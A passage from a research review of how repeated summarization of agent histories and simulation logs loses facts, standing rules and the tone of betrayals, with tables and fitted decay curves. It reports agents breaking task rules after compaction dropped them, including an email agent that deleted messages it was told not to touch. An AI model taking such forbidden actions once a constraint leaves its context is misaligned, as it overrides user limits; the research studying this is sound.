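By this measure, 40% of what the model could otherwise have recovered remained after one cycle and 32% after three. The first cycle removed 60%, and the next two removed about 11% each of what was left. A constant rate doesn't fit these results, because three cycles that each kept only 40% would have left 6%, and the model would have scored about 17% instead of 36.8%.

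The questions fell into three groups, and the correction changes how they compare:

| What the question was about | No conversation | After three cycles | Full conversation | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the user likes to work | 31.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 51% |
| Lessons from fixing mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Events, decisions and facts of the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 89.3% | 29% |

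User preferences survived best, partly because the model could guess many of them. Even after correcting for guessing, they survived much better than project facts. Preferences are general and come up repeatedly, while a project fact might be a single setting, such as a limit of 100 requests per minute. In a simulated town, a character sketch ("Bo is careful with money") is like a preference, and a promise made on a particular day is like a project fact.

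The small model probably got some of these answers wrong because it missed a fact that the summary mentioned briefly, next to 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. Length alone can't explain the drop, because the model did well on the original conversation, which was about as long. But a conversation may repeat and explain a fact, which a summary seldom does. Similar details or newer decisions in the new work could also make the fact harder to find. On the other hand, the new work could help, because the team generated it from the summary and it may repeat facts that the summary had kept.

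Part of the steep first drop may come from the distracting new text, which first appeared in cycle 1 along with the first summary and then stayed about the same in amount. Separating the two effects would require testing the summary alone and also the original conversation followed by the new text, but Dennis and colleagues report neither test.

They attribute the loss to the six-to-one shortening, which they say discards about 83% of the information each time. But their own results show that shortening a text doesn't remove the same share of its information. If every part of the text had shrunk in proportion, the original conversation would have taken up less than 300 tokens after the third rewrite. That space would hardly fit the answers to a third of the roughly 115 test questions for each conversation. The later rewrites probably gave already condensed material much more than its proportional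 share of the space, which would explain why they did less damage.

After three cycles, accuracy also varied between conversations, from 22.8% for a game project to 51.5% for a machine-learning project. The team ran the experiment to argue for an alternative, training the facts into the model's weights overnight, which reached 80.4% accuracy.

### Three task rules over thirty rewrites

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed much longer chains with stronger models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The task prompt appears only once, at the start, and contains three rules: do not copy the original into the submission, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. After the first compaction, the agent still sees a rule only if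 it restated that rule in its own summary.

Claude Sonnet 5 checked each summary for the three rules. One researcher also labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the rule). When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger than measured.

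On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules (69% retained), the tenth 1.93 (36%), the fifteenth 2.41 (20%) and the thirtieth 2.65 (12%). The summarizing prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The first rewrite removed 31% of the rules, and each later one removed an average of about 6% of those remaining. If every rewrite had removed 31%, less than 3% would have been left after ten. The loss again starts steeply, but here it continues through the thirtieth summary.

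The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three | Rewrites per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |

(The last column is an average over all the team's benchmarks, with compaction triggered at 160,000 tokens.)

Much of the later rise in missing rules could come from a change in which runs are left, because the model that omitted the most rules also went through the most rewrites. All three models contribute to the early points, but the late points must come mostly from GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if no model's summaries got worse during a run, the average number of missing rules would rise from 1.67 for an equal mix of the three models to about 2.25 once the Claude runs had ended. With only GPT-5.3-Codex left, it would reach 2.73,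 close to the 2.65 observed at the thirtieth rewrite.

This effect probably doesn't explain the whole curve. If each model's average number of omitted rules stayed fixed, the first summaries could average as few as 0.92 omissions only if about three quarters of them came from Claude. If the models contributed roughly equal numbers of summaries, the GPT models must have omitted far fewer rules at first than their overall averages, then more later. In Salle and colleagues' separate plots for each model, both GPT models already omitted more than one rule on average in their first summaries.

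Long runs can be unusual even within one model. In the longest GPT-5.3-Codex runs on another benchmark, the agent spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading files. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have little reason to restate it. A cleaner approach would be to compare the first and last summaries from only the runs that reached thirty rewrites. Few runs got that far, and the curve becomes less reliable after the 28th rewrite.

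#### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding assistant. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second judge from another model family. They dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

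The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can usually continue without knowing what it must not do. Likewise, an agent can keep fishing without remembering its pledge to take at most 10 fish. If models summarize simulations in the same way, the summaries would preserve the agents' current projects better than the promises that restrict them.

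#### Why the scores barely moved

Despite these losses, the two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did their tasks about as well with many compactions as with few. Their scores hardly changed when Salle and colleagues varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more rewrites. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with earlier compaction on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers. It scored 0.38 with the trigger at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

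The researchers' explanation is that an agent's progress is saved in files, which it can reread after a compaction, whereas the rules existed only in the prompt. The same problem can arise in a simulation that stores board positions or bank balances exactly but keeps promises only in the summarized history. Its agents could keep trading and moving armies competently after losing the record of who promised what, so a steady game score is poor evidence that the shared record is intact.

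It is less clear whether agents are more likely to break a rule when a summary omits it. The team looked at ProgramBench runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction. When a summary omitted a rule, the agent broke that rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases, compared with 3 of 1,040 when the summary kept it. The rate was about twice as high for omitted rules, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance.

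### How much a single rewrite removes

Much can be lost in the first rewrite, which every fact has to pass through. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a standing instruction in a history of about 100,000 tokens, had a model or another compression method shorten the history, and checked whether the instruction was still there. On average, the methods kept 17% of the instructions, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept 98% on one dataset and 6.7% on another. The team also collected 126 naturally occurring instructions from coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

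These figures are far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models as summarizers. They also placed the instruction at the start of an unrelated history, and they had assembled many of these histories from separate conversations. In the real sessions, users gave instructions about the work in progress. A pledge made in passing and followed by days of talk about other things is closer to Wang and colleagues' setup, while an alliance that the agents discuss every day is closer to the real sessions.

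The amount of text being summarized also matters. On one dataset, retention was about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew towards 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) similarly reports that summaries grew only about threefold when the input grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, so each summary token covered about 16 times as much text. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) found that 60% of the queried facts were missing after a single 36.7-fold compression.

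Rewriting every 10,000 tokens would preserve new events better, but the simulated year would then contain 730 rewrites instead of 87. Suppose a first-day fact has a 90% chance of surviving its first rewrite. To keep even the 1% chance of survival from the earlier calculation, it would need a 99.4% chance of surviving each of the other 729. Wang and colleagues measured individual compactions, so their results can't show whether frequent small rewrites or rare large ones preserve more over a whole run.

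Most language-model summarizers kept an instruction more often when it came near the end of the history, close to the request for a summary. A betrayal just before a rewrite may therefore be more likely to enter the record than one just after the previous rewrite. Calling the instruction an important constraint raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summarizer. Repeating it also helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions.

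When a small model copied users' instructions into a separate list, more than 90% of them survived. The summarizers could also have kept a one-line instruction, but they usually kept other material, so lack of space was not the main reason instructions were lost.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent loses an instruction. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions. This effect is much clearer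 than the one in ProgramBench, perhaps because the agent's next step was the forbidden one.

### Retelling the same text up to a hundred times

Agent studies rarely go beyond a few dozen rewrites. Retelling experiments can go further because the texts are short and no new events arrive. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into other languages and back 100 times.

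One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. By the hundredth, the money went to a small car, and the driver at fault had disappeared from the story. The number 50,000 appeared in every version shown, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a check that only searched for the number would have found nothing wrong.

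The researchers measured accuracy with FActScore, which breaks a text into small statements and calculates the share that the original supports. In chains that passed through both French and Thai and used two models, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-round score to 0.054, but the score after a hundred rounds was still 0.04. The scores fell little after the tenth round only because so few of the statements were still accurate by then.

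Accuracy declined slowly in chains where French was the only other language. When the models merely rephrased English news items, it fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. When Llama chose words with almost no randomness, its French translations lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. That fits the earlier finding that models which always choose the most likely word soon settle on a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Similar small models can produce a collapse, a steady decline or an early plateau, depending on the task and the settings.

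These results are better evidence of the possible shapes of drift than of its rate. Each round contained at least two translations, and translating into Thai with a small model is probably much more error-prone than summarizing English with a current one. But the models did not have to shorten anything or make room for new events. FActScore also ignores omissions, so a text that kept one true statement and dropped everything else would get a perfect score.

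#### Five summaries in a row

TransTrace, a dataset by Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, is closer to repeated summarization. It contains 700 chains that start from more than 200 paragraphs of news, medicine, law and other subjects. In the main chains, five people, or a language model five times over, each summarized the previous version in 50 to 60 words. The researchers propose three measures of what happens along the way:

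- The Information Degradation Rate (IDR) is the average difference in meaning between each text and the one just before it, as judged by an automatic similarity score.
- Meaning Preservation Entropy (MPE) adds up −p log p over the facts in the original, where p is the probability that a fact is still there, and averages the sum over the steps.
- The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index (CHPI) is the average probability that a summary does not follow logically from the original.

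None of IDR, MPE and CHPI measures cumulative drift. IDR compares neighbouring summaries, so it gives the same result for a chain that moves steadily away from the original as for one that alternates between two good paraphrases. MPE uses the term −p log p, which is close to zero both when a fact has almost certainly survived and when it has almost certainly disappeared. A fact with a 95% chance of survival adds 0.049 and one with a 1% chance adds 0.046, so a chain that lost everything could get an excellent score. CHPI compares each summary with the original but misses omissions. For example, "Three people fish in the lake" follows from the full story of the broken pledge but doesn't mention the pledge.

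The chains from the five language models drifted less between steps than the human chains (IDR of 0.113 to 0.206, against 0.243) and added less unsupported content (CHPI of 0.178 to 0.337, against 0.543). The paper nevertheless concludes that the language-model chains had the highest semantic drift, which contradicts these results. Its entailment score is not an independent check, because it equals one minus CHPI for every group except Llama 3, where the difference is 0.001.

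Acharjee and colleagues report only one average per chain, so we can't tell from their data whether the loss came in the first summary or built up over all five. They also tested chains in which a person and the model Llama 3 wrote one summary each. Those chains had a CHPI of 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.27 for five summaries by Llama 3 alone. The difference is consistent with unsupported content building up as chains get longer, but the human writer in the shorter chains could also explain it.

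### Which curve fits

The three studies with measurements at more than one point in a chain counted different things, but all of them found a loss that slowed down:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Early in the chain | Later | Average loss per later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Correct answers, corrected for guessing | 40% after 1 | 32% after 3 | 11% |
| Salle and colleagues | Task rules still in the summary | 69% after 1 | 36% after 10, 12% after 30 | 6% |
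| Mohamed and colleagues (French and Thai) | Statements that the original supports | 6% after 10 | 4% after 100 | 0.5% |

For agents that rewrite their own summaries, a steep first loss followed by slower decay fits better than a constant rate. In symbols, retention after t rewrites is

R_t = a × q^(t−1)

where a is the share that survives the first rewrite and q is the share that survives each later one. The data of Dennis and colleagues give a = 0.40 and q = 0.89, and those of Salle and colleagues give a = 0.69 and q = 0.94. The assumed 0.95 was therefore a fair guess for later rewrites but much too high for the first.

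Over the 87 rewrites of the simulated year, these values would leave about 4% and 13% of the whole history, compared with 22% at a constant 0.95. At either value, facts from the first day would have well under a 1% chance of surviving. The figures are extrapolations from 3 and 30 rewrites, and they apply to details that nobody mentions again and no software stores exactly. Keeping the last few days in full protects recent events only until they leave that window, when they still go through the first rewrite.

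Retention could still level off well above zero if some facts are so central that every summary keeps them. Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three rules, which hints that such facts exist, but its runs were too short to show what would happen by the thirtieth rewrite.

Colaco and Lahjouji's prediction that task errors grow faster and faster has less support. The scores of the two newer models in the study by Salle and colleagues did not fall. The only hint of acceleration came from GPT-5.3-Codex, whose scores began to decline after about eight rewrites and were roughly 0.10 below the average for the same tasks after 16 or more, although its longest runs were also unusual in other ways. Usefulness can even rise before it falls. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), memories at first helped agents with later tasks, but after enough updates the agents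 did worse than with no memory.

A smooth curve can also hide sudden losses. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy generally fell, but the rate and shape of the decline varied by system. When the model that maintained a memory was replaced, the memory could lose facts it had kept until then. A simulation that switches to a new model version halfway through a year might therefore lose old events that had survived dozens of rewrites.

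A fact can also stay in the record but become wrong. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), errors increased substantially with repeated rewriting, both about when something happened and about whether it had taken place or was only planned. Changes in tone need to be tested separately from the loss or distortion of facts.

Most researchers have run chains too short to distinguish slow decay from a plateau. After three rewrites, the curve fitted to the results of Dennis and colleagues is at 32%, and a plateau at 30% would look almost the same. After 20 rewrites, continued decay would leave about 5%, well below that plateau.

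## Whether betrayals soften in repeated summaries

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy the player of Italy writes, "France is a lying coward. It swore to stay out of Venice and then invaded." A summary could leave out the insult but still report that France broke its promise and invaded. It could also say only that relations between the two countries worsened over Venice, or not mention Venice at all. People who say that language models soften betrayals may mean any of these. There is good evidence that models remove hostile wording. The evidence is mixed on whether they make betrayals sound less bad, and some evidence contradicts the claim that they leave betrayals out.

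None of the experiments behind these judgements followed a broken promise through repeated summaries of a simulation. They used news articles, stories, social media posts and product reviews, and several tested only one round of summarization.

### Hostile wording

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 retellings each. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts and used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. At each step, a new call to the same model applied that instruction to the previous output. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which newer models have since surpassed.

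The researchers scored each version for toxicity, the probability from 0 to 1 that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable according to an automatic classifier. They also scored its positivity from −1 to 1 with a standard sentiment tool. To find out whether the chains had an attractor, they compared the first and last scores of many chains and fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score

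If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, every text keeps its score. If s is 0, every chain ends at I, wherever it began. The attractor is the score that further retelling would leave unchanged. Setting the final score equal to the initial one gives x = I + sx, and therefore

position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

The strength is the share of the distance to the attractor that a chain covers, on average, in 50 retellings.

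As an example with invented numbers, suppose I is 0.01 and s is 0.05 for toxicity. The attractor lies at 0.01/0.95, or about 0.011, and has a strength of 0.95. A very rude text that starts at 0.80 ends at 0.05. For positivity, suppose I is 0.10 and s is 0.80. The attractor lies at 0.10/0.20 = 0.50, a cheerful text, but has a strength of only 0.20. A gloomy text that starts at −0.60 reaches −0.38 after 50 retellings and −0.20 after 100, so it is still gloomy. An attractor's position is therefore of little use for predicting a run of realistic length unless its strength is also known.

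The method found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and text property. This is weak evidence, because random error in the initial scores also flattens the line and makes s smaller. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had significantly stronger attractors than positivity, and toxicity scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero. Instructions that left the model more freedom also produced stronger attraction, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. A narrator model asked to tell the story so far may therefore change the tone more than a model asked to update a list of events.

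The first rewrite was a poor predictor of later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's, but after nine retellings Llama-3-8B's versions were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

Newer models also tone down strong feelings. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed each text through 100 separate chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. One experiment used five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, from a flat announcement to one that began "I'M SHAKING". Another language model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

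The rating of the most excited version fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below a version that had been mild from the start. A moderately emotional post fell much less, from 4.02 to 3.17. The researchers also combined posts at all five levels into one text, which is closer to a shared record of several people's words. In that text, the rating of the most intense content fell from 6.85 to 2.51. Most of these posts were happy, so the models were muting emotion in general, which would include the anger in a message about a betrayal.

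A single summary can similarly reduce the anger in a text. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Comet. On average, 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger got a less angry summary, while 2.3% of the articles without anger got an angry one. Edge reduced anger in 73% of cases and Comet in 42%. A language model assigned the anger labels, which matched human labels 80% of the time in a small check.

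A summary could drop the insult from the message about Venice and still record the promise and the invasion. The omission would matter to a study of cooperation, though, because the outburst shows how Italy reacted to the invasion, and the other players may have heard it.

### How bad the event sounds

A calm account can still describe a serious wrong, so a low toxicity score doesn't show that a text has become milder about the event. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, the spread of positivity scores stayed much the same when models only rephrased. It changed more under the two looser instructions, which also led to more positive texts. With the Llama-3 models, positivity scores split into two groups, which a single straight line fits poorly. If one group of texts becomes more negative and the other more positive, the estimated attractor may lie between them, where few texts end up.

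The closest thing to a betrayal in any of these chains is another post that Ghafouri and Ferrara used. Its writer, furious at an employer after five years of work, says "they stabbed me in the back and forced me out". The researchers wrote four more posts about the same move to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. A language model then named the main emotion of each version and rated its overall tone, or valence, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

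| Emotion of the post | Same emotion after 100 relays | Same emotion after one more rewrite, for a human reader | Valence at the start | Valence after 100 relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 94% | 59% | 1.28 | 2.24 |
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% | 1.21 | 2.05 |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% | 1.01 | 4.09 |
| Joy | 89% | 92% | 7.00 | 6.81 |
| Hope | 32% | 24% | 7.00 | 6.75 |

(For disgust and anxiety after 100 relays, the paper also gives valences of 4.93 and 2.55 in another place.)

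The angry post became milder but remained clearly negative. The 94% figure probably overstates how much anger survived, because the judging model had to choose one of five emotions, with no option for "none". A restrained complaint about a former employer would still count as anger, since none of the other four emotions fits better. The valence rating doesn't have this problem, and it moved about one point on a seven-point scale over a hundred relays.

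Disgust almost disappeared from the post that condemned the employer's "corruption" and "absolute moral bankruptcy". After 100 relays, the judging model classified 61% of the versions as hopeful and 33% as anxious. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that emotions involving moral judgement survive less well than basic ones such as anger.

The two posts differ in another way that could explain the result. The angry writer says the employer forced them out, which is a specific act. The disgusted writer heaps abuse on the company without describing anything it did, and also says "I'm finally escaping to a new job". If a model drops the abuse and keeps the facts, what remains is someone who has escaped to a new job, which sounds hopeful. If this explanation is right, summaries should preserve a betrayal that involves a specific act better than general condemnation of someone's character. The experiment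 used only one post per emotion, which is too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

When the instruction changed from informing the next AI agent to informing a human reader, a single rewrite raised valence by 1.43 points, compared with 0.96 over the 100 relays before it. The share of angry posts fell from 94% to 59%, and 37% now read as hopeful. In a simulation, the summary that researchers read might therefore be gentler than the one the agents read, even if both come from the same record.

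#### Single summaries of news and reviews

The browser summaries of Xia and colleagues mostly became less negative. On average, 34.8% of negative articles received a neutral summary, and 8.8% of neutral articles received a negative one. If later rewrites had the same chances, the formula used earlier for "betrayal" and "misunderstanding" would predict that in the long run

0.088 / (0.088 + 0.348) ≈ 20%

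of the texts would be negative, whatever the original articles reported. But the first summary has the most to remove, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's angry post shows that a text can stay negative through many more rewrites. The 20% is more useful as a warning about extrapolating from one summary than as a forecast.

The results for fear differed from those for anger. Summaries reduced fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 11.7% of those that did not. A summary could also make a betrayal sound worse by keeping the broken promise and omitting the apology.

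Xia and colleagues also measured whether texts were favourable or hostile towards the two main US parties, which is closer to blame than general tone is. When their figures for both parties are pooled, about 26% of hostile articles and about 38% of favourable ones received a more neutral summary, so the browsers toned down praise at least as often as criticism. In a simulation, this would make a traitor look less bad and a loyal ally look less good, shrinking the difference between them.

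Older and mostly smaller models changed the tone in both directions almost equally often. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews once each, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the tone before and after. For the interviews, 8.9% to 13.1% of all summaries turned a negative text into a neutral one, depending on the model, and 7.3% to 8.6% turned a neutral text into a negative one. No more than 0.7% turned a negative text into a positive one.

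The reviews gave a different picture. There the most common change was from positive to neutral, with 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. The models were again moving towards neutral, but since many reviews praise the product, the usual effect was to make good news sound less good. (These percentages are shares of all summaries, while those of Xia and colleagues are shares of the negative or neutral articles, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.)

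Summaries can also add judgement. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied how 27 systems summarized BBC articles in one sentence. It counted a summary as "framed" if it steered the reader towards an interpretation, for example by using evaluative wording, making moral attributions or assigning responsibility. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than the people who wrote the reference summaries, while smaller models often framed it less.

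In one of Pastorino and Moosavi's examples, the human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The system's summary described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". This makes the event sound worse but omits the fact that made it a scandal. A record of a betrayal could likewise become more dramatic and less informative. They labelled only whether a summary had a frame, so their figures can't be used to tell how often the added judgement was harsher or milder.

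#### Who did it

An event can sound less serious when the sentence doesn't say who did it. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses "officer-involved shooting", a phrase in news reports that leaves unclear whether the officer fired. The paper raises the open question of whether summarizing systems reproduce such wording. In a summary, "the agreement over Venice broke down" has the same effect, since a reader can't tell which side broke it. A sentiment score might barely change, because "broke down" also sounds negative.

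Ghafouri and Ferrara found a related change in a text about data privacy. The original presented three views as ones that people hold. After 100 relays, the texts more often listed factors or principles of the issue, and they kept an average of only 0.91 of the three views. People who read a relayed version rated organizations that fail to balance the competing concerns as slightly less irresponsible than readers of the original did (5.42 against 5.92 on a seven-point scale). The original named no culprits, so this is indirect evidence about betrayals, but it is one of the few measurements of how relaying a text through many model calls affects readers' moral judgement. If summaries similarly turned a quarrel between two agents into a "challenge of coordination", the record would no longer show that one of them had a grievance against the other.

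### Whether the betrayal drops out altogether

The main evidence against the softening claim is about which details remain after repeated summarizing. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories from earlier studies of human retelling and asked it to shorten them, allowing it to omit information. ChatGPT then summarized its first summary, and then its second, and the researchers checked which of the original details remained. They ran five chains per experiment with the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023.

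When summarizing a story about a young woman's flight to Australia, ChatGPT kept negative details, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold, more often than positive ones, such as a move to business class. The difference was about 12 percentage points. The story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. When ChatGPT resolved the ambiguity, it mostly chose the negative reading.

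Other experiments point the same way. Warnings of danger, such as a shoe strap that can sprain an ankle, had a survival rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements about a product. ChatGPT also kept social information better than facts about the weather or a missed lecture, and it kept gossip, such as a student's affair with a professor, best. A betrayal is negative, social and a warning about a future partner, so on these results it should be among the last things to disappear.

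*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments on human retelling, reports that people also pass on negative and social information more readily than positive and non-social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think ChatGPT picked up these preferences from text that people wrote.

These findings are compatible with the muted tone in other experiments, because the researchers counted details and did not rate the wording. "A man stole a woman's bag" keeps the negative detail without any anger. A summary might therefore keep a betrayal but make it sound routine.

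The chains were short, however, and the model used is now old. Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two largely repeated that summary. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a model selects in one summary than of what remains after thirty. The texts were also short, complete stories with little besides the gossip to summarize.

In longer chains, one side of a conflict can disappear. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, which a councilman had voted against, warning of cost overruns. After 100 relays, the text was down to about 50 words and kept 34% of the 26 details the researchers tracked. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. The city's name survived in every chain, but the 6–3 vote survived in only 30%, and quotations were usually gone within three relays. Of the people who read a relayed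 version, 78% knew the cost of the project, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had objected.

Tran's objection disappeared even though it was both negative and social, but it was also a side issue in an article about a building project. A betrayal may disappear too if the summary is mainly about who controls which territory or how the town is doing.

Another of their experiments supports this idea. They relayed arguments about housing and about a controversial campus speaker, either one at a time or four together, and counted how many of each argument's key phrases remained. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its phrases when relayed alone and 14% when relayed with three others. The argument that a speaker's visit could lead to violence kept 28% alone and 29% with others. Adding other arguments generally hurt strong arguments less than weak ones, whichever side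 they supported. By analogy, a summarizing model might keep an invasion that changes the game and drop a small broken promise that mattered only to the two players involved.

A betrayal can also be lost because, unlike an affair or a theft, it consists of a promise and a later act that breaks it, and the two may be far apart in the log. If a summary drops the promise, the invasion of Venice looks like an ordinary move. If the invasion had a 90% chance of surviving a series of rewrites and the promise independently had a 60% chance, the record would keep both only 54% of the time. The coding-assistant summaries described earlier lost limits on behaviour much more often than requirements for the work itself, and a promise is a limit of this kind. Betrayals could therefore vanish from a record even if the model has no tendency to describe traitors favourably.

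The angry post doesn't settle the question either, because Ghafouri and Ferrara scored its emotion but did not check how many of the relayed versions still said that the employer had forced the writer out.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test could start from the raw logs of a cooperation experiment in which software records both promises and actions. Researchers would compare three versions of each betrayal, otherwise matched as closely as possible in wording, length and place in the log. For example, France might promise to stay out of Venice and then invade, make the same promise and keep it, or invade without having promised anything. If the summaries omit broken and kept promises equally often, the cause is general forgetting. If they omit broken promises more often, or describe the invasion more gently when it broke a promise than when there was none, that supports the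 softening claim.

The three meanings of softening need separate scores. For the facts, the method of Acerbi and Stubbersfield would work well. In the supplement to their preprint, Acerbi and Stubbersfield describe how they marked each piece of the original story as present or absent. For four of the five experiments, a second person who did not know the predictions repeated the coding. Applied to Venice, the coding might look like this:

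| Summary | Insult | Promise | Invasion | Who broke the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, a lying coward, broke its promise and invaded Venice. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| France broke its promise and invaded Venice. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| France invaded Venice. | no | no | yes | no |
| An agreement over Venice broke down. | no | yes | no | no |

Readers could judge how bad the event sounds by rating how serious and how deliberate the act seems, without knowing which rewrite the text comes from. A language model can do most of this rating if people check a sample, but its options must include "no betrayal here". Otherwise, the rating will have the same problem as the forced choice between five emotions.

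Researchers should rate the same events throughout the chain of summaries. Suppose half of the betrayals are serious, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, and half are minor, rated 4. If the summaries drop all the minor ones, the average rating rises from 6 to 8, even though the wording of the remaining events hasn't changed. Readers could mistake this for the summaries becoming harsher. Reporting the share of betrayals lost alongside the severity of those that remain avoids this mistake.

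Each log should go through both recursive and fresh summarization, at the same length and with the same model. Xia et al. and Acerbi and Stubbersfield both found large changes after one summary, so if a fresh summary is as mild as the 30th rewrite, the mildness can't be attributed to repetition. Researchers should add new history between rewrites, as happens in a simulation. In some runs the agents should never mention the betrayal again, and in others they should mention it as often as they mention kept promises. Otherwise the victims' complaints might keep betrayals in the record, and researchers would mistake this for the summarizing model's bias toward bad news.

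The number of different betrayals matters more than the number of chains. A hundred chains from one post give a precise result only about that post, as the comparison between anger and disgust shows. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 150 separate events in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% retention. The events should range from small broken favours to invasions, and the culprit should be clear in some and uncertain in others.

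Finally, a test should use the same instruction and model as the simulation under study. Edge and Comet differed widely on the same articles, and changing the audience had a larger effect on the angry post than a hundred relays did. A result for one narrator prompt may not hold for another, so a test should include at least a prompt that asks for a story, one that asks for a factual update, and one that tells the model to list broken promises.

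## How motives and doubtful reports get rewritten

A summary of a betrayal often includes a reason for it, and the reason changes how serious the act looks. If Bo exceeded the fishing quota by accident, Ana can keep trusting him, but if he planned it, she should probably be careful. Software can record exactly how many fish he took but can't measure his motive, so a summarizing model has to infer it from what the agents wrote and did.

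### Four kinds of evidence about a motive

A raw log can show what an agent told others about its reasons, what it wrote privately, what someone else inferred, and what its action suggests. Suppose the log of the fishing example also contains a private note by Bo, an entry in Ana's diary and the times of the catches:

| Kind of evidence | In the log | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Told to others | Bo tells Cy that he wanted the profit, and Ana that it was an accident. | Bo gave two explanations. |
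| Written privately | Bo's note: "Prices are high today. Take more than 10." | Bo planned to break the quota. |
| Inferred by someone else | Ana's diary: "Maybe Bo is saving for a boat." | Ana had a suspicion. |
| Suggested by the action | Bo caught his tenth fish at noon and went on until dusk. | Bo had time to stop. |

A careful reader would conclude that Bo probably broke the quota on purpose, for money. The boat is only Ana's guess.

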